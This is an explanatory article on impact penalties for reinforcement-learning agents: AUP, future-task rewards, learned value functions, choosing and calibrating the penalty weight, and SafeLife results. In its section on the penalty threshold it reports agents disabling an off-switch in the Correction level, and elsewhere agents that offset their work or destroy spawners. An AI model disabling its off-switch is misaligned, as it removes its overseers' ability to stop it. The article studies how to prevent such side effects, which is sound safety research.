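The dot product u(s) · h(g) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps this total to a number between 0 and 1, the range in which a goal's value must lie. A dot product of 2 gives a value of 0.88, and a dot product of 0 gives 0.5. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Krakovna and colleagues used here, a value of 0.88 corresponds to a goal between two and three steps away, and 0.5 to a goal between 13 and 14 steps away. An unreachable goal should have a value of exactly 0, which the sigmoid approaches but never reaches.

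This design saves a great deal of memory. In the living room with ten breakable objects, a table of values for every state and goal would have about 105 million entries. Five numbers for each of the 10,240 states and five for each goal come to 102,400, and the networks compute these when needed instead of storing them. Krakovna and colleagues tried lists of 5, 10 and 50 numbers, along with different numbers and sizes of hidden layers, and chose lists of 5.

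The agent updates the networks after every step. Suppose it took action a in state x and ended up in state y. The program draws ten goals and, for each goal g, compares

- the estimate V_g(x, a), the value of g after taking a in x
- the target γ · max over b of V_g(y, b), the discounted value of the best next action

The program then adjusts the networks to bring the estimate closer to the target. Krakovna and colleagues write the loss as the sum of the ten differences, unsquared. The program presumably squares them, since minimising the plain difference would push the estimates towards 1. Because the target contains a maximum, as in Q-learning, a step the agent took for its main task can improve the value estimates for ten other goals.

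The ten goals come from a store of 100 states that the agent has visited. Whenever the agent meets a state that isn't in the store, that state has a 1 per cent chance of replacing a random stored one. Each entry therefore lasts for 10,000 such encounters on average.

The store makes training manageable, but it changes which goals the networks are trained on. Every state is equally likely to be the next goal in theory, but a state must come up during exploration to enter the store, and states that come up often are more likely to enter. The agent explores less over time and stops exploring before training ends, so later entries come increasingly from its usual route.

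To move the reference agent forward, the program samples an outcome that the real agent has seen after a no-op in the same state. If the real agent has not seen one, the program assumes that nothing changes, as in the exact version. In Sushi, this means the dish stays still in the reference agent's world. Goals that involve the uneaten dish then still count, so until the real agent has tried waiting, it may have a reason to save the dish.

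In a deterministic world, the value of a goal for the pair of agents is the smaller of their separate values, so networks trained to estimate the separate values can also be used to calculate the pair's value. A training run on Soko-coin took 100,000 episodes at 0.2 seconds each, or about five and a half hours. The approximate values from the networks prevented side effects less reliably than exact values did.

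### Comparing the routes

| | AUP with tables | AUP in SafeLife | Future-task reward with a UVFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary tasks | 30 random rewards by default | One reward based on the screen by default | Reaching states the agent has visited |
| Estimator | One table per reward | One network per reward | One pair of networks for all goals |
| Learning of auxiliary values | Continues while the policy trains | Stops before the policy starts training | Continues while the policy trains |
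| Target of the estimates | Optimal values | Values of the auxiliary policy | Optimal values |
| Role of the no-op | Its Q-value in the present state | Its Q-value in the present state | Its outcomes since the start of the episode |

None of the three needs a simulator. All of them assume that the agent has a no-op action, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* notes that some environments don't have one. AUP needs a good estimate of the no-op's Q-value in every state the agent visits. Computing the future-task reward requires knowing what the no-op leads to, and an error at one step carries over to all of the reference agent's later steps.

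Freezing the Q-network gives the new policy a stable penalty to learn from, but the network can't improve when that policy reaches unfamiliar states. If the network keeps learning, the penalty changes while the agent is adapting to it. The SafeLife researchers suggest training the auxiliary values and the penalised policy at the same time with an off-policy method, which can learn from any policy's experience, as Q-learning does. They also suggest training a network to estimate the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) directly, since the penalty doesn't need the two Q-values separately.

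*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines parts of these approaches. It uses many random rewards, as in the original AUP, and updates a separate Q-function for each one from the same experience that trains a deep network for the policy. This is affordable because the world is a grid of seven by five squares. The update rule differs from Q-learning:

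Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

The update rule can raise an estimate but never lower it. In a deterministic world this is harmless if the estimates start low, because the agent can achieve again any value it has achieved once. If outcomes depend on chance, the estimate reflects only the best result so far. For example, an action that leads to a value of 10 one time in ten and to 0 otherwise is worth 1 on average, but its estimate rises to 10 and stays there. The rule would also be risky with neural networks, since it would never correct an overestimate.

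### Newer ways to learn many value functions

Outside research on side effects, learning many value functions at once has become a field of its own. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent first trains without knowing its task, then receives a reward function and must act well without further training or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) divides the methods into direct ones, which learn the value for each reward, and compositional ones, which learn something else from which the values can be computed.

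The UVFA is a direct method for goals. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a recent, related method to measure reachability. One network learns V(s, g) from a fixed set of recorded steps. Its training goals mix the current state, later states from the recording and random states, so many examples have a goal the agent reached. The UVFA of Krakovna and colleagues instead draws goals from the store whether or not the agent later reached them.

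The newer network also avoids taking a maximum over actions, some of which may not appear in the data. Its asymmetric loss penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which moves its estimates towards the best outcomes in the recordings. Such a network could replace the UVFA in the future-task reward, which compares states. It would be less convenient for AUP, because the program can't use state values to compare two actions unless it can also predict where they lead.

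Direct methods can also handle rewards other than reaching a goal. Functional Reward Encoding represents a reward function by a sample of states and their rewards. One network compresses this sample into a code, which other networks take as an input to estimate values. The training rewards include goals, weighted sums of state features and the outputs of random neural networks. A random network gives similar rewards to similar states, so it provides the variety of AUP's original random rewards in a form that another network can learn.

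Compositional methods start from the fact that the rules of the environment stay the same when the reward changes. For a fixed policy, let M(s, s⁺) be the expected number of visits to state s⁺ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. The value of any reward r is then

V(s) = Σ over s⁺ of M(s, s⁺) · r(s⁺)

Once the agent knows M, it can evaluate the policy on a new reward by multiplying the entries of M by the states' rewards and adding up the results. *Successor features* do the same with features instead of states. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three features: standing by the window, having flowers in the vase and standing at the bookshelf. If the features' discounted totals under some policy are (4, 3, 2) after the no-op and (4, 0, 2) after breaking the vase, a reward with weights (1, 2, 0) gives a value of 10 after the no-op and 4 after the breakage. The agent can reuse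 the same totals to evaluate the policy with any other weights.

Attainable utility, however, requires the best policy for each reward rather than one fixed policy. *Universal successor features* therefore also take the weights w as input and estimate the discounted totals for the policy that is best for w. A single network could then supply the Q-values for any number of auxiliary rewards. But these rewards can depend only on the chosen features, so if the features leave out the vase, no reward can depend on it, whatever the weights. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that learning the features separately can also add to the errors, and describe a 2026 method, TD-JEPA, that learns the features and the estimates together.

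*Forward-backward representations* do without features chosen in advance. They approximate the discounted visits by a dot product of two learned vectors, F(s, a, z) for the start and B(s⁺) for the state visited. For a reward r,

z_r = the average of r(s) · B(s) over the training data
Q_r(s, a) = F(s, a, z_r) · z_r

In theory this gives the optimal values for any bounded reward. If the reward is 1 at a single goal g and 0 elsewhere, z_r is proportional to B(g), so the Q-value is a dot product between a vector for the start and a vector for the goal, much as in the UVFA. This Q-value counts every visit to the goal, whereas the future task ends at the first. To compute an AUP penalty, a program would draw some auxiliary rewards, calculate z for each one and subtract the Q-value of the no-op from that of the action.

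An agent using these methods to choose an action only needs to know which Q-value is highest, but an impact penalty depends on how much the Q-values differ. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows earlier work in adding a loss that pushes F · z towards actual action values, and another that stops the vectors B from collapsing into a few directions. The first loss matters more for an impact penalty than for choosing actions.

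*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learning from a fixed dataset can produce wrong values for actions outside it. It describes remedies that lower the values of those actions and raise the values of actions in the data. These remedies suit an agent that should avoid the unknown, but if the data contain few no-ops, they would also lower the value of doing nothing, and harmless actions would seem to increase the agent's abilities by comparison.

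A penalty also might not need a method that works for every reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that if the distribution of tasks is known, the features should be optimised for it, which forward-backward representations don't do. The designer of an impact penalty knows the distribution, having chosen the auxiliary rewards or the probabilities of the future tasks. However, the distributions for which we can compute the best features may not lead to the features we would want.

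Di Ventura and colleagues exactly calculated the errors of several compositional methods in a four-room grid with 104 states. The methods had comparable total errors and differed mainly in where the errors came from. These are errors in the resulting policy's task performance, so they do not directly show how accurate an impact penalty would be.

Goal-conditioned learning has been part of this work since Krakovna and colleagues used the UVFA. Searches of preprints found no impact penalty that uses successor features, forward-backward representations or another zero-shot method, though one may have been published elsewhere. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, lists the need to compute optimal auxiliary Q-functions among AUP's main limitations and replaces them with arbitrary scoring functions. The designer no longer has to train value networks for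 the penalty, but the penalty then measures lost ability only if the scoring functions do.

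## Setting the strength of the penalty

The penalty weight sets how much lost ability the agent will accept in exchange for task reward. The robot in the living room breaks the vase if the weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high. Naiff and Goel consider choosing the weight an open problem even for a designer who has a correct measure of impact.

### Why the weight has no natural unit

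The size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, so a weight of 0.67 is neither high nor low by itself. Dividing the penalty by SCALE corrects for this. In the vase example, the deduction for breaking the vase is λ · 6/24. If the designer multiplies all three auxiliary rewards by 10, the deduction becomes λ · 60/240, which is the same amount.

A constant added to the auxiliary rewards doesn't cancel. Adding 0.1 to each auxiliary reward at every step raises each Q-value by 25 at γ = 0.996. PENALTY stays at 6 because it depends only on differences between Q-values, but SCALE rises from 24 to 99. At λ = 0.67, the deduction for breaking the vase falls from 0.17 to 0.04. Turner and colleagues mention dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead, which cancels the effect of either multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a constant or adding one. If the mild action is stepping round the vase, with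 a penalty of 0.2, then the deduction is λ for that step and 30λ for breaking the vase. The division fails in any state where the mild action's penalty is zero.

The size of the primary reward is also arbitrary, and SCALE does not correct for it. Turner and colleagues prove that a designer who multiplies the primary reward by c must also multiply λ by c to keep the same optimal policy. If the reward for the kitchen door were 100 points instead of 1, λ would have to be 67 instead of 0.67.

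The future-task reward avoids half of the problem because the value of each goal lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted bonuses add up to at most β. Krakovna and colleagues describe β as the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. If the current task is worth 1 point and β = 10, an agent would abandon the task if completing it meant losing more than a tenth of its average ability to reach future goals.

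### Why reaching the goal pays 1 − λ

In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, λ = 1 is a threshold. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after that. Every Qᵢ(s, a) for the last step is therefore 0, and

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ over i of |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = SCALE(s)

The penalty divided by SCALE is exactly 1, so an agent that reaches a goal worth 1 receives 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent receives a negative total for reaching the goal and no penalty for the no-op, so it never finishes. This holds for any random auxiliary rewards the program draws.

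The threshold explains why, in the Correction level, model-free AUP and starting-state AUP avoided disabling the off-switch only when λ was above 1. With λ that high, the agent gains nothing by reaching the goal, so it has no reason to stay switched on. It passes the level because it has given up the task, not because the penalty reflects the harm of disabling the switch.

All this depends on how episodes end. Finishing the task counts as a total loss of ability only because the auxiliary values stop at the goal. A real robot would still be in the kitchen, able to dust the bookshelf. If the designer computed the auxiliary values as though the world carried on, the last step would incur about the same penalty as any other, and λ = 1 would have no special meaning. λ = 1 also has no special meaning in Offset, which has no goal square. Dividing the penalty by that of a mild action also moves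 the threshold. In the living room, the penalty for reaching the door would be 24/0.2, or 120, times λ, so the robot would stop finishing its task at λ = 1/120.

The future-task reward has no such threshold, because it pays its bonus in full when the task ends.

### How wide the useful range is

SCALE fixes the upper end of the useful range at about 1, but the lower end depends on how strongly the auxiliary values respond to the harm. In the vase example, the detour's two-step delay now lowers the return by 0.008 · (1 − λ), since reaching the goal yields only 1 − λ. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty 0.225λ larger than that of the three ordinary steps that replace it. The robot therefore takes the detour when λ is between roughly 0.03 and 0.97. Above that range, the penalties for ordinary steps exceed what remains of the goal's reward.

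The range of weights that work is much narrower in the room with ten breakable objects and independent random rewards, where breaking an object lowered the attainable reward by only 0.01 per cent. If we again ignore travel time, the robot avoids the breakage only when 0.0001λ is more than 0.008 · (1 − λ), so λ must be between 0.988 and 1.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump from a weight that produces inaction to one that produces harm. In the room with ten objects, steps of 0.1 would skip the useful weights in this way.

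Some tasks have no useful range of λ. Suppose that a careless plan earns a reward of 1 with an impact of 1, and a careful plan earns 0.4 with an impact of 0.5. If λ is below 1, the careless plan has the highest penalised reward. If λ is above 1, doing nothing has the highest. No value of λ makes the agent choose the careful plan, although a cap of 0.5 on impact would, at least among deterministic plans.

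Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on impact at which the penalised agent makes the same choice as an agent whose impact is capped. This helps if the designer knows where to set the cap. They also give a Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty expresses a prior belief and λ controls how far the agent may move away from it, but neither interpretation specifies a value for λ.

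### Picking the weight by trial

Designers usually try several values of the penalty weight λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. The designer only has to check whether the agent completes its task, but this check can't detect harm. If the penalty doesn't respond to a particular side effect, or if a reduction in λ skips the range where the agent is both effective and safe, the first agent that works can also cause damage.

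Krakovna and colleagues used a version of this rule for β. They tried 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and kept the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward. A designer can always measure the task reward, unlike the hidden score the group had used to choose the weight in 2018. For agents that estimated the bonus with a UVFA, they accepted 90 per cent of the full reward. In Soko-coin with two coins, 90 per cent is an average of 1.8 coins, so the agent could leave one behind in a fifth of its episodes.

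In SafeLife, λ increases linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 while the policy trains on the penalised reward. Without SCALE, this 0.1 is not comparable with the 0.67 in the gridworlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* explains that the low initial weight lets the agent concentrate on its task, and the rising weight then gradually pushes it to earn the same reward with fewer side effects.

If the penalty is large from the start, the agent learns to do nothing. An untrained agent rarely earns any task reward, but nearly everything it tries changes some auxiliary value and is penalized. The no-op is never penalized, so PPO makes it more likely. The agent then mostly waits, so it rarely encounters the rewards that would have made acting worthwhile.

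One rule lowers λ and the other raises it, but they are compatible. The designer can raise λ within each training run and lower its final value from one run to the next. The final value still matters, since SafeLife agents stopped moving altogether when it was too high. Because λ starts low in each run, the agent can cause side effects with little penalty early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real home.

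### Adjusting the weight after each loss

These rules fix the weight before the agent is in use, and none of them limits how often harm will occur. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati let the weight change during use instead. In each state the agent has a list of candidate actions and a score U(s, a) for how useful each one is. It chooses the action with the highest

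U(s, a) − λ · Σ over i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where a₀ is a *baseline action*, such as the no-op. This has the form of AUP, but the functions qᵢ can be any scores, including ratings from a language model. The penalty affects the choice of action directly and not the training reward, so nobody has to retrain the agent when λ changes.

After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm. The designer sets a target α for the average loss and a step size η, and the program updates the weight:

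λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α)

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, a violation with a loss of 1 adds 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, to the weight λ. A safe step removes 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.01. Nine safe steps cancel one violation, so the weight stays level when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati leave out SCALE because the program tunes λ anyway. If every score doubled, half the weight would have the same effect.

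The rule also relaxes the penalty whenever things go well. Fifty safe steps in a row lower λ by 0.5, which may be enough for the agent to start doing harm again. The target is therefore an allowance as well as a limit. (The weight can even fall below zero, where the agent would favour actions that alarm the scoring functions. A designer can prevent this by never letting it go below zero.)

The update rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023). In one of the paper's simulations, a robot moves through recorded pedestrian traffic while the rule adjusts the weight its planner gives to distance from people. The robot avoided collisions as long as the step size was large enough for the planner to react to people nearby. With a step size near zero, the weight hardly changed and the robot ran into people.

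### A bound on the average loss

Adding up the updates from step 0 to step t shows how far the average loss can be from the target:

average loss = α + (λ_{t+1} − λ₀) / [η · (t + 1)]

The average can exceed α only if the weight has risen. The weight can't rise indefinitely. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent chooses the baseline action in every state. At or above λ̄ the loss is 0 and the weight falls, and a single update from below adds at most η. The weight therefore never goes above λ̄ + η, which gives

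average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / (t + 1)

The bound needs these assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Every candidate action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero.
- The baseline action never causes a loss.
- The program observes the exact loss, between 0 and 1, immediately after each action.
- The starting weight λ₀ is at most λ̄ + η.

It needs no assumption about which states the agent meets, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

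Suppose that λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 0.10. After 100 steps, the average loss is at most 0.10 + 11/100, or 21 per cent, which is more than double the target. An agent that does harm whenever λ is below 1 comes very close to this bound. It commits 12 violations in a row before the weight is high enough, and 20 in all in the first 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the bound is 11.1 per cent. Starting with a high weight also helps, since λ₀ = 1 lowers the bound for 100 steps to 11 per cent.

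The designer doesn't know λ̄ in advance, but Overman and Bayati show that a weight of B/κ is enough to prevent all harm, where B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty of any harmful action. If B is 5 and κ is 10, that weight is 0.5. Errors in the scores can reduce κ by up to twice their total size, so errors totaling 4 could raise the required weight to 5/(10 − 8), or 2.5. If the errors total 5 or more, this argument no longer guarantees that any weight is enough.

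If losses are reported up to D steps late, the bound rises by D/(t + 1), so a delay of ten steps adds about 10 percentage points after 100 steps and about 1 point after 1,000. Systematic errors in the reports, unlike random ones, don't average out over time. If an observer misses half of all violations, the program holds the reported rate near 10 per cent while the real rate is near 20 per cent.

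Some agents, such as a robot that needs time to brake, can't become safe in a single step. For these agents, Lekeufack and colleagues require only that the average loss over K steps be low when the weight stays high throughout. The 1 in the bound then becomes K, which for K = 10 raises the limit after 100 steps from 21 to 30 per cent.

### Results in text games and a gridworld

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no no-op, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. With λ₀ = 0 and η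 = 0.1, they ran ten games of 100 steps for each setting. These are the results for *Hero of Kendrickstone*:

| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets, and stricter targets led to higher weights. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5 per cent target to the small number of steps. At the 15 per cent target, the agent earned as much reward as it did without a penalty and committed about two fifths fewer violations.

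In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, reducing violations lowered the reward more. The agent's violation rate fell from 30 per cent without a penalty to 8.2 per cent at the 10 per cent target, but its reward fell by about a quarter, from 435 to 332.

These results are good evidence that the rule can hold a measured rate near a target, but weaker evidence about side effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations for every action before the agent chose one, so a program could have ruled out all the actions with excess violations. An impact penalty is supposed to help when no such counts are available. The loss as defined can also exceed 1 when an action involves several violations, though the theorem doesn't allow this. A separate test on software-engineering tasks produced rates of harm close to the targets.

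Overman and Bayati compared a changing penalty weight, λ, with a fixed one on a 10-by-12 grid. The agent has to reach the far corner without harming wildlife, which is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Eight auxiliary rewards, one for each species, penalise entering squares where that species lives, and the program computes their Q-values exactly. One agent keeps λ at 0.2, and the other adjusts it with the aim of causing any harm on 22.5 per cent of steps.

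Over five runs of 1,000 steps, the two agents did harm at almost the same rate, 22.5 per cent with the fixed weight and 22.9 per cent with the changing one. The agent with the changing weight earned more reward (70 against 62), and its rate of harm varied much less between runs. Shorter runs of 70 steps show how the behaviour differed:

| | Summer, fixed λ | Summer, changing λ | Winter, fixed λ | Winter, changing λ |
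|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 88 | 61 | 19 | 55 |
| Longest wait, in steps | 24 | 14 | 33 | 12 |
| Squares visited | 34 | 24 | 19 | 36 |

In winter, the agent with the fixed weight mostly stood still, while the agent with the changing weight explored. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a correct trade-off because each square has less wildlife then. But over both seasons combined, the changing weight led to slightly more harm than the fixed weight, 116 against 107. The loss only records whether a step did any harm, so the rule controls how often harm happens, not how much.

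The comparison isolates the effect of changing the weight, but its fixed-weight agent differs from the AUP agents of Turner and colleagues. It subtracts the penalty, without SCALE, when it picks an action, and never learns a policy for the penalised reward. Its auxiliary rewards also refer directly to the harm that the test measures, whereas random rewards contain no information about that harm.

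### What calibration requires

The main limitation of this method is that it needs observed losses. It doesn't require a list of side effects in advance, but someone has to recognise each side effect after it happens. Otherwise, λ falls as if the step had been safe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many realistic settings reliable labels are scarce, or the labels come from another system that makes mistakes.

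The agent also has to do real harm before the weight rises. Lekeufack and colleagues describe an alternative that calibrates the weight beforehand, on n trial runs in a simulator or on recorded data. In terms of a penalty weight, the designer picks the lowest λ for which the average loss in the trials is at most

α − (1 − α)/n

and the expected loss on the next run is then at most α. With 100 trials and a target of 10 per cent, the average loss must be no more than 9.1 per cent. A target of 1 per cent requires at least 99 trials, and with exactly 99, none may involve any loss. The next run must resemble the trials statistically, and a higher weight must never increase the loss. An impact penalty can break the second condition, because with a starting-state baseline, a higher weight may be what makes the agent block the pallet.

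The baseline action must also be safe. If doing nothing causes harm, as it would in a moving car, raising the weight pushes the agent towards causing it. The losses continue, so the weight keeps rising, and the bound no longer applies. Even the wildlife grid doesn't fully meet this condition, because standing still counts as harm when animals appear in the agent's own square.

Overman and Bayati warn that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring individual actions. A target of 1 per cent permits about 100 violations in 10,000 steps, and a disaster with a loss of 1 counts as only one of them. The disaster raises λ by less than η, and only after the damage is done. Many of the side effects that impact penalties are meant to prevent are also rare. A robot can break the only vase in a house just once, which over 1,000 steps is a violation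 rate of 0.1 per cent, well below the 1 per cent target.

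## Testing whether the trained penalty reduces side effects

A learned penalty can fall during training while the damage stays the same, because the value estimates may not respond to that damage. A test therefore needs a separate measure of harm that the agent never sees. It also needs to include the task reward alongside the harm, since an agent can avoid causing damage by standing still.

These figures mean little without comparisons. An agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty shows how much damage the task causes by default. Comparison with an agent that loses points for every change to its surroundings shows whether value functions work better than counting changes. The test levels should also be new to the agent, because after thousands of attempts at one level it may have learned a harmless route there and still do damage in the next. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019),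 in *SafeLife 1.0*, call this "safety by overfitting". They built SafeLife partly because earlier tests relied on small, handmade levels.

### SafeLife and its harm score

In SafeLife's *append* tasks, the agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates on a blue square. In its *prune* tasks, the agent earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if a cell it created dies or a red cell comes back. It also earns 1 point for reaching the exit.

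The green patterns among these cells, which don't affect the reward, are fragile. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. One new cell beside a stable green pattern can therefore destroy the whole pattern a few steps later. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it, because the cells around the agent can't come alive or die by themselves.

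The harm score compares the green cells with what they would have become without the agent:

1. The program runs the level from its starting state, without the agent, for as many steps as the episode lasted. It then records the next 1,000 states.
2. It also records 1,000 states that follow from the state in which the agent left the level.
3. For each square, it calculates the share of states with a green cell there, once for each recording.
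4. It finds the cheapest way to turn one set of shares into the other by moving green cells around the grid. The total cost is the score.

Moving a cell by d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the score. This is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the distance grows. Each missing or surplus cell adds 1, so the score is 4 if the agent destroys a stable block of four green cells.

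Because the score is averaged over 1,000 states, a pattern that blinks on and off gets the same score whichever phase it is in, and the score includes damage that spreads after the agent has left. Random patterns still differ between two runs in which nobody touches them, by about 10 per cent of the average number of random cells.

The score uses an inaction baseline from the start of the episode, which gave some agents trained on it an incentive to offset their work. This incentive is absent when the score is used only for testing, because the agent is not rewarded for lowering it. Wainwright and Eckersley warn against using the score in training because the agent would then learn to pass this particular test. They also rule out any training penalty that singles out cells of one colour. AUP meets this condition because its encoder receives only the brightness of the screen.

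### Penalising every changed cell

*SafeLife 1.0* reports results for PPO agents with and without a very simple penalty. The penalty deducts a fixed amount when a cell changes from its starting state and returns that amount if the cell changes back. It ignores cells that belong to the task. The agents trained on generated levels and then played each of 100 fixed benchmark levels ten times.

Without a penalty, side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents kept improving at the task, but their side effects did not fall further. Tests should therefore compare a penalised agent with a fully trained unpenalised one, because even an ineffective penalty would look good against an untrained agent. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the remaining damage partly to mistakes, but mainly to a reward that gives the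 agent no incentive to avoid it.

The simple penalty helped somewhat in static levels, but the agents remained far from safe, and with larger penalties they stopped completing their goals. The penalty failed in levels with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random, because the deductions accumulated early in each episode whatever the agent did and outweighed the task reward. In an otherwise empty area, an agent trained with this penalty would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new cells. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for recording machine-learning experiments, gives this as an example of a penalty that causes side effects.

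### AUP on four tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. It compared AUP with plain PPO, deep Q-learning (DQN) without a penalty, a version of AUP that replaced the encoder with a random projection, and the simple state-difference penalty.

For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels, which they call curricula. They trained each kind of agent five times on each of three curricula and three times on the fourth, with different random seeds. This makes 18 runs for each method and task, except for DQN, which has 15 because they didn't train it on the fourth curriculum. They tuned the settings on append-still-easy and used them unchanged on the other tasks.

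The table compares each method with plain PPO at the end of training.

| Task | AUP with encoder | AUP with random projection | State-difference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% of the side effects, slightly more reward | Small reduction in side effects, less reward than AUP with encoder | Few side effects, less reward than AUP with encoder |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% of the side effects, similar reward | No difference on either | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
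| append-still (more green cells) | 63% of the side effects, less reward | Slightly worse than AUP with encoder on both | Fewer side effects than AUP with encoder, even less reward |
| append-spawn (with spawners) | 39% of the side effects, 111% of the reward | 52% of the side effects, same reward as AUP with encoder | Usually no reward at all |

AUP with the encoder reduced side effects on every task, but its best result was on the task the researchers had used to tune it. It reduced side effects by about a quarter to about three fifths on the other three tasks, which are a fairer guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

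In the three static tasks, the state-difference penalty did as well as AUP or better at limiting side effects. This is partly because the penalty counts changed cells, which is close to what the hidden score measures when nothing moves by itself. AUP earned more reward in those tasks, which the researchers attribute to how it treats reversible changes. AUP hardly penalises an agent for pushing a crate that it can push back, while the state-difference penalty deducts points for every crate out of place.

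The comparison used only one weight for the state-difference penalty, the one that had worked best for Wainwright and Eckersley. A lower weight might have let that agent match AUP's reward and still cause fewer side effects in static levels. The choice of weight is less likely to explain the result in levels with spawners, where the state-difference agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

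The random projection is difficult to judge because one sentence in the paper lists it among the methods that did extremely poorly on append-spawn, but the figures and later discussion indicate that it succeeded. It made little difference on the other tasks.

### Reward and episode length

Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance, but AUP matched or exceeded PPO's reward on three of the four tasks. The AUP researchers note that the claim may hold for optimal policies without holding for trained ones. On append-still-easy, PPO converged after 2 million steps, and AUP overtook it by step 2.8 million, even though AUP's first 1.1 million steps only prepared the penalty. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty may work as a *shaping reward*, an extra signal that makes the task easier to learn.

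If it is right, part of the fall in side effects may come from greater competence. On append-spawn, AUP had 39 per cent of PPO's side effects per episode, but its episodes were only 67 per cent as long, which left less time for accidents. Its rate per step was therefore about 58 per cent of PPO's. On append-still, adjusting for episode length makes the reduction larger. AUP had 63 per cent of PPO's side effects per episode, but its episodes lasted about 780 steps and PPO's 472, so its rate per step was only about 38 per cent of PPO's.

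These ratios are rough because an agent doesn't do damage at a constant rate, but they suggest that the penalty made the agents more careful on both tasks. They also suggest that the totals overstate the effect for append-spawn and understate it for append-still.

### Changing the settings

The researchers then varied AUP's settings on append-still-easy, using three newly generated curricula for each number of levels and five seeds for each curriculum.

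| Setting | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | 8, 16, 32, or a new one for each episode | Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels |
| Numbers in the encoder's code | 1, 4, 16, 64 | Longer codes mostly led to more side effects |
| Number of auxiliary rewards | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Poor results with more than two |
| Final penalty weight λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 | More cautious at 0.5, and no movement at all at higher weights |

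Adding auxiliary rewards has the opposite effect here from the one in the gridworlds, where the small Options level needed about five. Averaging over more rewards should make the penalty more reliable if the values are accurate, so errors in the learned Q-functions are an obvious possible cause.

An agent that stops moving scores well on side effects but earns no reward, so a chart of side effects alone could make the highest penalty weights look best.

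The sweep also repeated the default settings, which gave 98 per cent of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects. In the main comparison, the same settings on the same task gave 27.8 per cent of PPO's side effects. The two experiments averaged their results differently and probably used different levels. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* notes that AUP's performance seems sensitive to which levels are generated. The 27.8 per cent figure may therefore be partly due to a favourable set of levels, and "between a quarter and a half" describes the result on this task better.

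### Levels the agent has not seen

The main comparison does not meet the last condition for a fair test. The researchers evaluated each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, partly because PPO seemed unable to learn from one level at a time and needed a curriculum. With only eight levels, an agent can learn where the green patterns are.

The sweep is a better test because, when every episode takes place in a new level, the last 100 episodes measure how the agent behaves in levels it has never played. AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO in such levels, regardless of the length of the encoder's code. With a 16-number code, AUP greatly reduced side effects without losing reward.

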